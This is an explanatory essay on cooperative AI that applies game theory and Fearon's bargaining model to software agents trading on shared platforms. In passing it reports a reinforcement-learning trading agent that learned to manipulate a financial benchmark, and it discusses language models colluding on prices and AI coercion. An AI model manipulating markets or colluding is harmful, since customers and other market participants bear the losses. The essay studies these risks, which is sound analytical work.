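# Cooperative AI: can shared infrastructure, standards and norms prevent zero-sum conflict between AI systems?

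## What cooperative AI studies, and the claim to be tested

Cooperative AI is the branch of AI research that studies how agents with partly different goals can reach outcomes they all prefer. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed the field under that name. The field borrows most of its concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

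Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes a typical case. AI agents from different companies meet on a platform, where they buy services from one another, share resources and negotiate agreements. They serve users with different goals, and the platform's owner may have little control over what they pursue. Companies have begun to build such markets. In June 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched one in which AI agents hire each other and settle the payments themselves (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). Mastercard opened a service for payments between agents the same month (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026). By October, a Mastercard executive was calling the arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point" for agent commerce in an interview (Roberts, *AI agents are shopping like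 never before*, 2026). Product launches and a vendor's enthusiasm are weak evidence of how much agents trade, but they show that markets of this kind now exist.

Two kinds of software agent recur in the research. The first is a language-model agent, which is a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text) set up to pursue a goal over several steps. It receives instructions, proposes an action such as sending an offer, gets the result back as text, and proposes the next action. The second kind learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions and receives a numerical score for each result, and an algorithm adjusts it so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn this way in a shared environment, so each one has to learn while the others' behaviour is changing.

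### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a courier company's agent holds a delivery slot that the company does not much need, and an animation studio's agent holds an hour of reserved computing time. Each item is worth 1 to the firm that has it and 2 to the other firm. The agents agree to swap, and each must decide whether to send its item before it learns what the other has done. Sending is *cooperating*; keeping the item is *defecting*. The courier's result comes first in each cell:

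| | Studio's agent cooperates | Studio's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Courier's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Courier's agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma, the most studied game in the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that simple exchange has this structure whenever each side values the other's goods above its own, and concludes that any market must overcome or avoid the dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an experimental comparison of language models in such games, uses the same four pairs of payoffs.

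The two agents are the *players*, and the numbers are their *payoffs*. A payoff represents everything the player cares about in an outcome. If the courier's agent also cared how the studio fared, its payoffs would already reflect that, and the game might no longer be a dilemma.

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other does. If the studio's agent defects, the courier's agent moves from 1 to 0 by cooperating and raises the studio from 1 to 3. If the studio's agent cooperates, the courier's agent moves from 3 to 2 by cooperating and raises the studio from 0 to 2. Defecting is therefore a *dominant action*, meaning it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The courier's agent can work this out from its own payoffs alone, without predicting what the studio's agent will do.

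A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. A player that switches from mutual defection to cooperating lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Under mutual cooperation, either player can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting, and when only one player cooperates, that player can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting.

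Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation (2, 2) to mutual defection (1, 1). A change that leaves someone better off and nobody worse off is a *Pareto improvement*, so moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is one. Moving from 1, 1 to 3, 0 is not, even though the total rises from 2 to 3, because one player ends up worse off.

Analysing a game with several stages requires one more concept. Suppose the studio's agent can file a complaint after both have moved, which lowers each side's payoff by 2. It announces that it will keep the computing hour, and will complain if the courier's agent keeps the slot. The courier's agent now gets 0 by sending the slot and 1 − 2 = −1 by keeping it, so it sends the slot. The studio's agent gets 3, its highest possible payoff. Neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, so this extortion is a Nash equilibrium. But it rests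 on a threat that the studio's agent would have no reason to carry out, since complaining after the courier's agent had defected would only turn its own 1 into −1. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* rules out such bluffs by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches in play. In this game, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection with no complaint. The distinction matters because most schemes for sustaining cooperation rely on some threat of punishment, and a threat that nobody would carry out is unreliable.

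### Other games with room for cooperation

In a *zero-sum game*, such as chess, whatever one player gains the others lose, so no outcome is better for everyone. In a *mixed-motive game*, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A *social dilemma*, such as the prisoner's dilemma, is a mixed-motive game in which each player does better by defecting, yet all do better if they all cooperate than if they all defect.

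The *public goods game* extends the problem to groups. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, each of three players has 1 unit and can put it in a common pot. The pot grows by half and is split equally among all three, regardless of who contributed. Each contributed unit therefore returns 0.5 to every player, which leaves the contributor 0.5 worse off and the other two 0.5 better off. If all contribute, each ends with 1.5; if none does, each keeps 1. If only one holds back, that player ends with 2 and the others with 1 each, while a lone contributor ends with 0.5. Defection is again dominant, because contributing loses a player 0.5 whatever the others do. Shared software projects create roughly the same incentives.

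In the *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues give, hunting the stag together yields 1 each, hunting hare yields 0 whatever the partner does, and hunting the stag alone yields −1.2. Neither hunter is tempted to cheat, because hunting stag is the best response to a partner who hunts stag. The difficulty is that both hunting hare is also a Nash equilibrium, and the safer one. Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner joins in with a probability above 1.2/2.2, or about 55 per cent. A hunter that thinks its partner equally likely to do either will therefore hunt hare, and two such hunters will miss a gain that both wanted.

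### From computer tournaments to a research field

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, ran the first known experiment on the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they had two colleagues play it a hundred times to see whether people would settle into what we now call the Nash equilibrium, which in this game is steady defection. The colleagues did not settle into it. John Nash replied that this proved nothing about a single round, because a hundred linked rounds are a different game.

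Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who was interested in the prisoner's dilemma because he worried about nuclear war, invited experts to submit programs that would play repeated games of it against one another. Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, says he got the idea from computer chess. The simplest entry, tit for tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It won again in a larger tournament with 62 entries. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), which Axelrod wrote with the biologist William Hamilton, then argued that reciprocity can get started among asocial creatures and resist invasion once established. None of this work required the players to be kind or human, so later researchers could study the same question in learning machines.

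For a long time, machine-learning researchers mostly studied problems other than cooperation. The field's celebrated multi-agent results were in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, all contests with a winner and a loser. Using keywords as a rough proxy for topic, Dafoe and colleagues found that about 10 to 15 per cent of the citations from machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers to multi-agent work went to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics. Researchers had a mathematical reason to prefer two-player zero-sum games, which are unusually easy to solve. Dafoe and colleagues thought these games were a poor guide to what AI systems would meet in the world. They also thought research on cooperation was urgent, because cooperation depends on vocabularies, protocols and precedents set early, and a society that deploys AI systems carelessly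 may lock in bad ones.

Dafoe and colleagues sorted the abilities that cooperation needs into four groups, and the games above show why no single one suffices. *Understanding* means predicting what other agents will do and knowing what they want. Sometimes it is enough, as when two researchers who would both gain by working on the same problem fail to coordinate only because one does not know what the other prefers. In the stag hunt, both hunters can know all the payoffs and still end up with hares. *Communication* helps there, because a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed has every reason to follow through. In the prisoner's dilemma, announcing an intention to cooperate is worthless, since defecting gives a higher payoff whether or not the other player believes the announcement. The players need *commitment*, such as a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does. Where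 agents cannot bind themselves unaided, they need *institutions*, sets of rules that range from informal norms to legal systems and can change the payoffs or link one game to another. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions is the harder and more important part.

AI alignment, the effort to give an AI system the goals its human principal intends, is a separate problem. Dafoe and colleagues call it "vertical" coordination, between a person and a machine working for that person, and contrast it with "horizontal" coordination among several principals whose wishes all count. Cooperative AI mostly takes the goals as given. The swap between courier and studio shows why alignment alone is not enough, since both agents can finish at 1, 1 because they serve their firms faithfully.

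### The claim, in five premises

There are two broad ways to get such agents to cooperate. The first is for developers to instruct or train their own agents to be more public-spirited. Tewolde objects that, on an open platform, there is no guarantee that every participant has been instructed or trained this way, or that the effect will survive pressure to earn more. The second is a *cooperation mechanism*, which changes the rules or information of an interaction to make cooperation stable without changing the agents' goals. Shared infrastructure, standards and norms belong mainly to this second approach, and the claim to be tested is that they can keep AI systems with different owners out of destructive conflict.

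The claim is hard to test when stated that simply, so the version below is a reconstruction. Dafoe and colleagues argue for parts of it, as does Tewolde, but neither sets it out as a single argument.

1. Most conflicts between AI systems are not strictly zero-sum.
2. Rules and infrastructure can make cooperation pay for each agent.
3. Real AI agents find cooperation, and keep to it, when it pays.
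4. Developers, platforms and governments can adopt standards and norms and enforce them, even on strong agents.
5. The resulting cooperation does not come at others' expense.

The whole argument depends on premise 1, because a zero-sum game has no Pareto improvement for an institution to secure. Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare among possible games. They say they believe it is also rare in the world, but a count of possible games cannot establish that.

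Premise 2 is a mathematical question, and it is where the claim looks strongest. Tewolde and colleagues prove that four families of mechanism, including repeated play and enforceable contracts, can each support mutual cooperation as a subgame perfect equilibrium under suitable conditions. They acknowledge that universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the proof does not show that agents will cooperate. Premise 3 therefore needs separate evidence from experiments with trained agents and language models.

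The theorem also assumes that somebody keeps the records and collects the payments, which is the subject of premise 4. A standard is a published specification that lets independently built systems work together, and a norm is a shared rule about what one ought to do, upheld by disapproval or punishment. Both belong with *agent infrastructure*, the technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact. Strong agents are the hard case. If the studio's agent could break into the courier's booking system and take the slot, it would have little reason to join a scheme that made it pay.

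Premise 5 is included because "cooperation" in game theory refers only to the players. In one of the social dilemmas in *CoopEval*, two sellers choose prices between $2 and $5. Each gains by undercutting the other, and this incentive drives both prices down to $2. The cooperative outcome is for both to charge $5. The customers are not players, so the game's payoffs don't include their losses. Outside the game, an agreement to charge $5 would be *collusion*, which is cooperation among some agents at the expense of others outside the agreement.

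## Which conflicts are zero-sum and which only look it

A game is strictly zero-sum when the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. The total need not be zero, so some writers say "constant-sum". If two agents are dividing 10 units and cannot change that total, a contract or a shared protocol can move units from one agent to the other, but it cannot make both better off.

Two players can rank every outcome in opposite orders and still not be in a zero-sum game. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example with a single decision. The first player can decline, which leaves both players with $0, or sacrifice, which costs it $1 and brings the second player $3. Without payments between them, neither outcome is better for both. But the sacrifice raises their combined total from $0 to $2, so if the second player pays the first $2 to make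 it, each ends up $1 ahead. More generally, Dafoe and colleagues note that an action that leaves one player worse off but benefits the other can create a common interest wherever payoffs are not perfectly opposed.

They also argue that pure conflict occurs almost only in two-player games, because adding a third player usually lets two of the players cooperate, even if only against the other. This supports premise 1, that most conflicts between AI systems are not strictly zero-sum, but partly because it counts two agents ganging up on another as cooperation.

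Wars, lawsuits and price wars are not zero-sum either, though people often describe them that way. Fighting harms both sides, so both would be better off reaching the same result without it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines *conflict* as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that leaves a Pareto improvement unused, meaning a change that would make at least one side better off and none worse off. On that definition a zero-sum game cannot contain a conflict, because any gain for one side is a loss for another.

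Hammond and colleagues distinguish conflict from two other failures. *Miscoordination* happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together, and *collusion* happens when agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, where people want them to compete. To demonstrate miscoordination, they trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, where cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, where they pull over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither driver would have gained by blocking the road, so an agreed rule would have been enough to prevent the failure.

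Hammond and colleagues expect failures of this kind to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable, because in those cases the agents' own objectives are at odds with the outcome people want. *Institutional AI* (2026), which studies collusion between language models in simulated markets, draws on the same taxonomy and lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem.

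Hammond and colleagues describe Jesse Clifton's earlier research agenda on cooperation and conflict, from 2020, as a set of promising research directions for a world with transformative AI, whereas in their own report they try to explain how the failures come about.

### Splitting a game into a shared part and a rival part

Kalai and Kalai show how to separate the common interest in a two-player game from the conflict. Let A be the first player's payoff in some outcome and B the second player's, both in a common unit such as money. Then:

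- A = (A + B)/2 + (A − B)/2
- B = (A + B)/2 − (A − B)/2

The term (A + B)/2 is the same for both players, as if they were on a team. The term (A − B)/2 goes to one player and comes out of the other's payoff, so taken alone it is a zero-sum game. Applied to the swap between the courier's agent and the studio's agent, the split looks like this:

| Outcome (courier's agent first) | Payoffs | Shared part, for each | Rival part |
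|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2 | 0, 0 |
| Cooperates, defects | 0, 3 | 1.5 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| Defects, cooperates | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

The agents get the best shared payoff, 2, by cooperating. In the rival part, each does best by defecting, whatever the other does, and when both defect each gets 0. Kalai and Kalai call the sum of these two payoffs the *coco value* (short for cooperative-competitive), which here is 2 + 0 = 2 for each agent.

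In the table, an agent that defects against a cooperating partner loses 0.5 in the shared part but gains 1.5 in the rival part, and this net gain of 1 makes defection attractive. Calculating the shared part for every outcome also tests whether a game is zero-sum. If the shared part never varies, the game is zero-sum and the agents have nothing to gain jointly by cooperating.

Players can collect the coco value only if they can make binding agreements and side payments, and if they care only about expected money, not risk. The method covers two players, and they must be able to check any private information after the game. The value therefore measures what a good mechanism could deliver, not whether agents would achieve it.

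### Why a costly fight leaves room for a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight even when they know war is destructive. His model applies to any two agents that can either split a prize or fight for it.

Suppose two sides are competing for a prize worth 10. If they fight, the stronger side wins with probability 0.7, the winner takes everything, and each side bears a cost of 1. The stronger side can expect 7 − 1 = 6 from a fight, and the weaker side 3 − 1 = 2, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives the stronger side more than 6 and less than 8. In general, let p be the stronger side's probability of winning, and let c₁ and c₂ be the stronger and weaker sides' costs as fractions of the prize. The *bargaining range* for the stronger side's share then runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂, so its width equals the combined cost of the fight.

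The result needs three assumptions, all of which Fearon thought were mild. There must be a true probability of winning, even if the sides estimate it differently. Neither side may prefer a gamble to a sure share equal to its expected value, and the prize must be divisible.

Inside the range the two sides are still strict rivals, since 7.5 for one means 2.5 for the other. But both want to save the 2 units that a fight would destroy, which is the most a mechanism can save. The room for a deal therefore depends on how much a fight would destroy. If each side lost only 0.1 by fighting, the range would shrink to between 6.9 and 7.1, and a small misjudgement would be enough to miss it. This matters for software, where Hammond and colleagues warn that coercion could take fewer resources and become more widespread if AI systems get better at attacking other systems and defences do not keep up.

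Keeping the peace can also use up resources. *The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, lists the costs of peace as a cause of war alongside Fearon's. In the example, if monitoring the agreement took more than 1 from each side, no split could make both better off than fighting. Cooperation infrastructure has to use fewer resources than the conflict it prevents would, and its advocates seldom quantify this.

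### What stops the deal

If a better deal nearly always exists, something must keep the two sides from finding or trusting it. Fearon suggests that the obstacle may be private information that each side has reason to misrepresent, an inability to make binding promises, or a prize that nobody can divide.

Suppose the stronger side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, without knowing whether a fight would cost the weaker side 1 or 2. A weaker side with a cost of 1 will accept a demand of up to 8, and one with a cost of 2 will accept up to 9. A demand of 8 is therefore always accepted. But if the stronger side puts the chance of the higher cost at 80 per cent, demanding 9 gives it 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4 on average, so it does better by running a one-in-five risk of a fight. Asking the weaker side about its costs doesn't help, because it would claim a cost of 1 either way.

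Fearon's example is July 1914, when Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they expected Russia to bluster. Sometimes a state also hides its strength because revealing it would help its opponent. In 1904, Japan could not show Russia how well prepared it was for war without giving away its plans.

AI systems have one advantage here because others can in principle inspect their code. Hammond and colleagues report that DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) found new efficient equilibria when agents can reveal private information conditionally, with a guarantee that doing so will not leave them worse off. DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that machine-readable code could make this conditional disclosure easier for AI systems than for people.

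How much that helps depends on what the secret is. A program could perhaps prove how it will respond to an offer, but inspecting it may not reveal what its owner would really pay for a delivery slot. An agent that has found a hole in a rival's security faces the same problem as Japan, because proving that it has found the hole lets the rival close it. Hammond and colleagues note that such bargaining failures come from incentives, so general progress in AI may not remove them. AI systems should suffer somewhat less than states from doubts about each other's intentions, and about as much from doubts about what their owners want.

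Even when both sides know everything, they can still fight because they can't make binding promises. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

The same thing can happen with the prize of 10. Suppose the stronger side wins with probability 0.9 if it strikes first and 0.5 if the other side does. It then needs at least 9 − 1 = 8 to hold back. The weaker side would win half the time by striking first, so it needs at least 5 − 1 = 4. Together they need 12, which is more than the prize. A split of 7 and 3 would still be better for both than an open fight at the original odds, but under any split at least one side would gain by striking first. Fearon thought first-strike advantages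 this large were rare between states and that they mostly made other causes of war worse. He gave more weight to shifts in power over time, where a rising side cannot credibly promise to limit its demands once it is strong.

AI could make commitment problems easier or harder to solve. Programs may be able to bind themselves in ways that people cannot, for example by letting others read their code before a deal, though Hammond and colleagues describe many of the results on this as still theoretical. The same ability would make threats more credible. An attack at machine speed may also leave the other side no time to respond, as with the gunslingers. The evidence about AI gives less guidance on this cause of conflict than on Fearon's other two.

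Indivisible prizes seem to be the smallest obstacle to a deal. Fearon pointed out that states can usually pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. He noted that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When two dynasties wanted the Spanish throne in the nineteenth century, they could in principle have alternated kings, but that would have been politically absurd. So a prize often looks indivisible because politics limits which deals people will accept.

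Most of these devices should be easier for software agents to use than for states. Agents can already pay one another on the marketplaces that opened in 2026, and they can take turns using a processor by the second without the concerns about national honour that states can have. But an agent can use a lottery or a side payment only if its owner has authorised it, and a lottery also requires a binding promise that the loser will accept the result.

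### Cases that look zero-sum

Hammond and colleagues say that in the vast majority of real-world strategic interactions, the parties' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. They do not give a count, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Examining the cases that seem most likely to be exceptions is more useful.

*Bidding for one item.* Suppose the courier's agent values an item at 8, the studio's agent values it at 6, and the seller has no other use for it. In an open auction the price rises to 6, so the courier's agent gains 2, the studio's agent gains nothing and the seller gets 6. The bidders could instead agree to keep the price near zero, with the courier's agent paying the studio's agent 3 to stay out. The courier's agent would then gain about 5, the studio's agent would gain 3, and the seller would get almost nothing. The total is 8 in both cases, so everything the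 bidders gain by cooperating comes from the seller, and no agreement could make all three better off than the auction does. This is the problem with counting alliances against a third player as support for premise 1.

*High-frequency trading.* When two trading programs race to take the same mispriced offer, whatever one captures the other misses. But competing to be faster can leave both firms worse off. Suppose the offer is worth 2, equally fast programs each capture half of it on average, and a speed upgrade costs 0.6. If neither firm upgrades, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 1.4 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets 0.4. The decision to upgrade is a prisoner's dilemma, even though the contest for the offer is zero-sum, and a rule that made speed worthless would help both firms. A program can also profit by misleading other traders. In an experiment by Shearer and colleagues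 (2023), cited by Hammond and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning agent trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. Such manipulation damages the information everyone else relies on.

*A race for market share.* Shares always add up to 100 per cent, so a contest for share alone is zero-sum, but the competitors' total profit can vary. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the example of two hot-dog vendors who each choose daily between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. If the second went to the airport instead, they would earn $600 and $80, raising their total from $400 to $680.

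The second vendor needs compensation for leaving. The shared part of the game is largest when the vendors separate this way, at $340 each. In the rival part, the first vendor can secure an advantage of $100. The coco value is therefore $440 for the first vendor and $240 for the second, which they can reach if the first pays the second $160 to work at the airport. Both earn more than before, and the people at the airport get hot dogs. The people at the beach lose a choice of vendor. The example also holds prices fixed, so it leaves out the main reason regulators worry about rivals dividing up a market.

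### Agents that care about being ahead

Some agents do face a strictly zero-sum game because of how their payoffs are defined. If a developer rewards two agents only for their rank against each other, one can move up only if the other moves down. Such agents also have no reason to avoid a destructive fight. If each loses 5 units, their ranking stays the same, so the losses that create Fearon's bargaining range don't affect their rewards.

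In the late 1980s, the international relations scholar Joseph Grieco argued against optimists about cooperation between states. He said that states worry about *relative gains* and may turn down a deal that benefits them if it benefits a rival more. If AI agents, or the companies behind them, have the same concern, a game that looks mixed-motive may be close to zero-sum in practice.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how strongly agents must mind each other's gains before their common interest disappears. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each agent 1, but each subtracts k times the other's payoff from its own. Cooperation is then worth 2 − 2k to each agent and defection 1 − k, so both are better off cooperating as long as k is below 1. The common interest disappears when k reaches 1, where each agent minds the other's gain as much as it values its own.

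But cooperation gets harder to sustain well before that point. With k = 0.5, the benefit of mutual cooperation over mutual defection falls from 1 to 0.5, while the gain from defecting against a cooperator rises from 1 to 2. The objection therefore weakens premise 2, that rules can make cooperation worthwhile, more than it weakens premise 1.

Duncan Snidal replied that the concern weakens as the number of players grows. Suppose each of ten agents cares only about its lead over the average of the others. If two of them make a deal that gives each 1 unit, the average of each partner's nine competitors rises by only 1/9, so both partners move ahead, though the other eight fall behind.

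Robert Powell replied that states need not care about relative gains for their own sake, but have to worry about a partner's gains when the partner could use them to attack. Fearon cites Powell's models to support the gunslinger point, that conditional cooperation fails when one betrayal can eliminate a player. On this view, the objection has little force between agents that swap delivery slots for computing time under a working legal system, but much more between agents that could take over each other's systems.

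AI agents might also acquire a preference for being ahead of others from training. Hammond and colleagues raise the possibility of a bias towards zero-sum thinking, and suggest that developers could reduce it by changing the human-written data or the training process. Either change would alter the agents' preferences, which a cooperation mechanism by definition does not do. A platform can avoid rewarding agents by rank, but it cannot control whether an owner has already trained an agent to beat others.

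## When a cooperative act that costs now pays later

David Hume described two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one who would have to help first expects nothing in return, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the story as a prisoner's dilemma in which the players move one after the other. It shows that taking turns does not solve the dilemma, because the second player does better by not helping and the first can predict this.

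If the farmers expected another harvest next year, they would reason differently, because refusing to help now could mean losing help later. This is the simplest support for premise 2, that rules and infrastructure can make cooperation benefit each agent. A platform can do this by bringing the same agents together again and letting them remember what happened, without changing their goals or the payoffs of any single deal.

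### How much future is enough

Suppose the courier's agent and the studio's agent can repeat their swap. After each round there is a chance δ, the *continuation probability*, that another will follow. Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs of a round:

- T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator (here 3)
- R, the reward for mutual cooperation (2)
- P, the punishment for mutual defection (1)
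- S, the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (0)

A player using *grim trigger* cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. If both players use it, each earns R in every round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so each expects R/(1 − δ) in total. A player that defects at the start gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) is no smaller than that, which rearranges to:

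δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the swap, this threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. At δ = 0.8 the agents expect to play five rounds. Against grim trigger, an agent that always cooperates expects a total of 10, while one that defects from the start expects 7, with 3 from the first round and 4 from the rest. At δ = 0.4 it expects about 3.3 from cooperating and 3.7 from defecting, so the threat is too weak to deter defection.

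Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, punishes more lightly. A defector can win back cooperation by cooperating for one round while its partner retaliates. The most tempting way to exploit tit for tat is therefore to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 3, 0, 3, 0 instead of 2, 2, 2, 2. Alternating stops being worthwhile when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which in this game is also 1/2.

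But tit for tat generally fails the stricter test of subgame perfection, which requires that agents have an incentive to carry out their threats. Suppose both agents use it at δ = 0.8 and the courier's agent defects once. If the studio's agent retaliates, the two alternate defections, and the studio's agent expects a payoff of 3/(1 − 0.64), or about 8.3. If it keeps cooperating instead, it expects 10, so a self-interested agent would not retaliate. Grim trigger passes the test because once each agent expects the other to defect forever, defecting is its best response. Its weakness is that both agents would rather return to cooperation after a breach. If they can communicate, they might agree to do so, which makes the threat of punishment a weaker deterrent.

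### Why the rest of the population matters

A strategy's success also depends on who else is playing. Suppose δ = 0.8 and a share p of the agents on a platform use tit for tat, while the rest always defect. Two tit-for-tat agents expect 10 each. When one meets a constant defector, it loses the first round and then defects too, for 0 + 4 = 4, while the defector gets 3 + 4 = 7. Two defectors get 5 each. If the platform pairs agents at random, the average payoffs are:

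- tit for tat: 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p
- always defect: 7p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 2p

Tit for tat does better only if p is above 1/4. In general, p must exceed (1 − δ)/δ, which is two-thirds of the population at δ = 0.6 and about 1 per cent at δ = 0.99. Below that threshold, a developer who releases a reciprocating agent makes the agent's user worse off, although everyone would gain if enough developers released one.

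Reciprocators can overcome this if they meet each other more often than chance would allow. If they are only 5 per cent of the agents but have 30 per cent of their dealings with one another, they average 5.8 and the defectors about 5.1. Brian Skyrms (2004), as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, modelled unconditional cooperators and defectors who choose their partners by past results, with the same payoffs as the swap. Both kinds learned to choose only cooperators. If the two kinds are equally common, each cooperator then plays three games per round on average. It gets 2 from the cooperator it chooses, 2 from a cooperator that chooses it and 0 from a defector that chooses it, for a total of 4. A defector plays only the game it starts and gets 3. A platform that lets agents choose partners, and shows them enough to choose well, therefore provides some of the deterrence that punishment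 would.

### A known last round

If both agents know that their contract covers exactly ten swaps, the argument for cooperation fails. Nothing follows the tenth swap, so each will defect in it. Neither can then be rewarded or punished for what happens in the ninth, so they will defect there as well, and the same reasoning, called *backward induction*, carries back to the first swap. It also applies when both know only an upper limit on the number of swaps. For this reason Tewolde and colleagues have a biased coin flip decide after each round whether the game continues.

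The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that people still play long games of fixed length much as they play games with no known end, except in the last few rounds. One explanation is that a slight doubt about whether the other player will follow the logic of defecting in every round can make it rational to cooperate for a long time. If so, cooperation is less secure between software systems whose owners can inspect and test them thoroughly, because that leaves less room for doubt.

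### Mistaken and misread moves

The thresholds so far assume that agents always do what they intend and always see correctly what the other did. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents have been cooperating, and in round 3 the studio's agent fails to register a slot that the courier's agent did send:

| Round | Courier's agent | Studio's agent | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | cooperates, but looks like a defector | cooperates | 2, 2 |
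| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0, 3 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 3, 0 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0, 3 |

The agents now average 1.5 instead of 2 until another mistake, which may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. In a long game, any error rate below one-half, however small, lowers the average to (T + R + P + S)/4 = 1.5, the same as if both had chosen at random. Grim trigger is even more fragile, since one misreading ends cooperation for good.

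The right remedy depends on the kind of mistake. Robert Sugden studied players who know when they have defected by accident and can atone by cooperating more in later rounds. *Contrite tit for tat* follows this idea. If the courier's booking system fails and its agent knows it, the agent accepts one retaliation without retaliating in turn, and cooperation resumes. Contrition doesn't help in the table's example, because the courier's agent did nothing that it needs to atone for.

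*Generous tit for tat* covers both cases by forgiving some defections. In the swap, a defector gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next round if that round happens and the partner retaliates. If the partner forgives with probability g, defecting brings no net gain as long as 2δ(1 − g) ≥ 1. The further δ is above its minimum of 0.5, the more defections an agent can forgive. It can forgive none at δ = 0.5, up to 37.5 per cent at δ = 0.8, and close to half when the game is almost certain to continue. A formula by Per Molander (1985) also gives a limit of one-half for these payoffs.

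*Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R and changes it after P or S. After one mistake, two such players both defect for a round and then return to cooperating. When Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated evolving populations with errors, 90 per cent of the runs reached steady cooperation, and strategies close to this one dominated more than 90 per cent of those. It would be a poor choice for the swap, though, because exploiting it is worthwhile for any δ below 1. A player that exploits it gets 3 and then 1, which is the same total as two rounds of cooperation, but with the larger payoff first.

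Results like these rarely hold in other settings. Tit for tat, which won both of Axelrod's tournaments, came fourteenth of fifty when researchers closely replicated the contest about twenty years later. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found that none did well in all the settings (*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, 2024). So a platform has little reason to prescribe one strategy to every agent. It would do better to reduce the errors, for instance with a delivery receipt that both sides can read.

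### Larger groups and changing partners

In the three-player public goods game, a player who defects while the other two contribute gets 2 instead of 1.5, and then 1 in every round if the others stop contributing. The threshold is again (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1) = 1/2, so a larger group does not necessarily need a longer future to sustain cooperation. But accidental failures are more frequent in larger groups. If each agent accidentally fails to contribute 1 per cent of the time, at least one agent fails in about 3 per cent of rounds in a group of three and about 63 per cent in a group of a hundred. In the larger group, cooperation would end almost at once if agents stopped contributing whenever anyone failed.

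If the group tolerates some failures to contribute, a member can hold back on purpose. Molander (1992) studied players who keep contributing as long as a certain number of others did so in the previous round. Under some conditions, the only stable population was a mix of players who shared one such threshold and players who never contributed. Withholding contributions is also a crude punishment, because it hurts contributors as much as the member who held back.

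Agents have less incentive to cooperate when their partners change. Suppose a platform pairs its agents at random each round, and a victim punishes only the agent that cheated it. At δ = 0.8, a cheat can expect four more rounds. If it has m possible partners, it will meet its victim in 4/m of those rounds on average and lose 1 each time. It gained 1 by cheating, so it gains overall if m is more than 4. At δ = 0.99, m must be more than 99. Some writers give the same explanation for why people are more courteous in villages than in cities.

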